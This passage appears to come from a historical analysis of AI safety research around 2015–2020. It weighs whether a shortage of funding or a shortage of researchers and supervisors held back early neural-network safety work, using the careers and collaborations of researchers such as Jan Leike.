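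The ten papers came from a small, connected group, which suggests that few researchers both knew machine learning and cared about its long-term risks. Christiano and Amodei worked on both *Concrete Problems* and the human-preferences paper, then on debate and the fine-tuning of language models. Owain Evans, who led the FLI project behind *Trial without Error*, read drafts of the human-preferences paper, whose co-author Jan Leike commented on *Trial without Error*. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, appears in the acknowledgements of three of the ten papers.

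Leike's career also shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. In 2016 he was the lead author of a mathematical paper for which MIRI got partial credit. By June 2017 he was training deep networks at DeepMind. His move put a suitable researcher in a team that had money, the latest tools and a different outlook, so it fits all four explanations equally well.

Most of the evidence that money sat unspent comes from the end of the period. By 2020 the larger technical groups were having trouble hiring while their reserves grew. In 2015 there had been more good applicants than grants, although few of the winning projects concerned neural networks. The main limit may therefore have shifted from money to people as donors arrived. Neural-network work could have been short of people all along. Testing that would require the rejected FLI proposals, which would show how many capable deep-learning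 researchers had asked for money and not received it.

Most of the fellows published no safety research in their first two years or so, even though they had the technical skills and the funding, so a lack of skill was evidently not the only obstacle. They may have lacked supervisors who worked on safety, or found other questions more interesting. If the obstacle was a shortage of supervisors, money could have relieved it only slowly. A student who started a five-year PhD on a grant in 2015 would finish in 2020 and start supervising others later still. With a delay that long, a shortage of researchers would look the same in the records as an earlier shortage of money.
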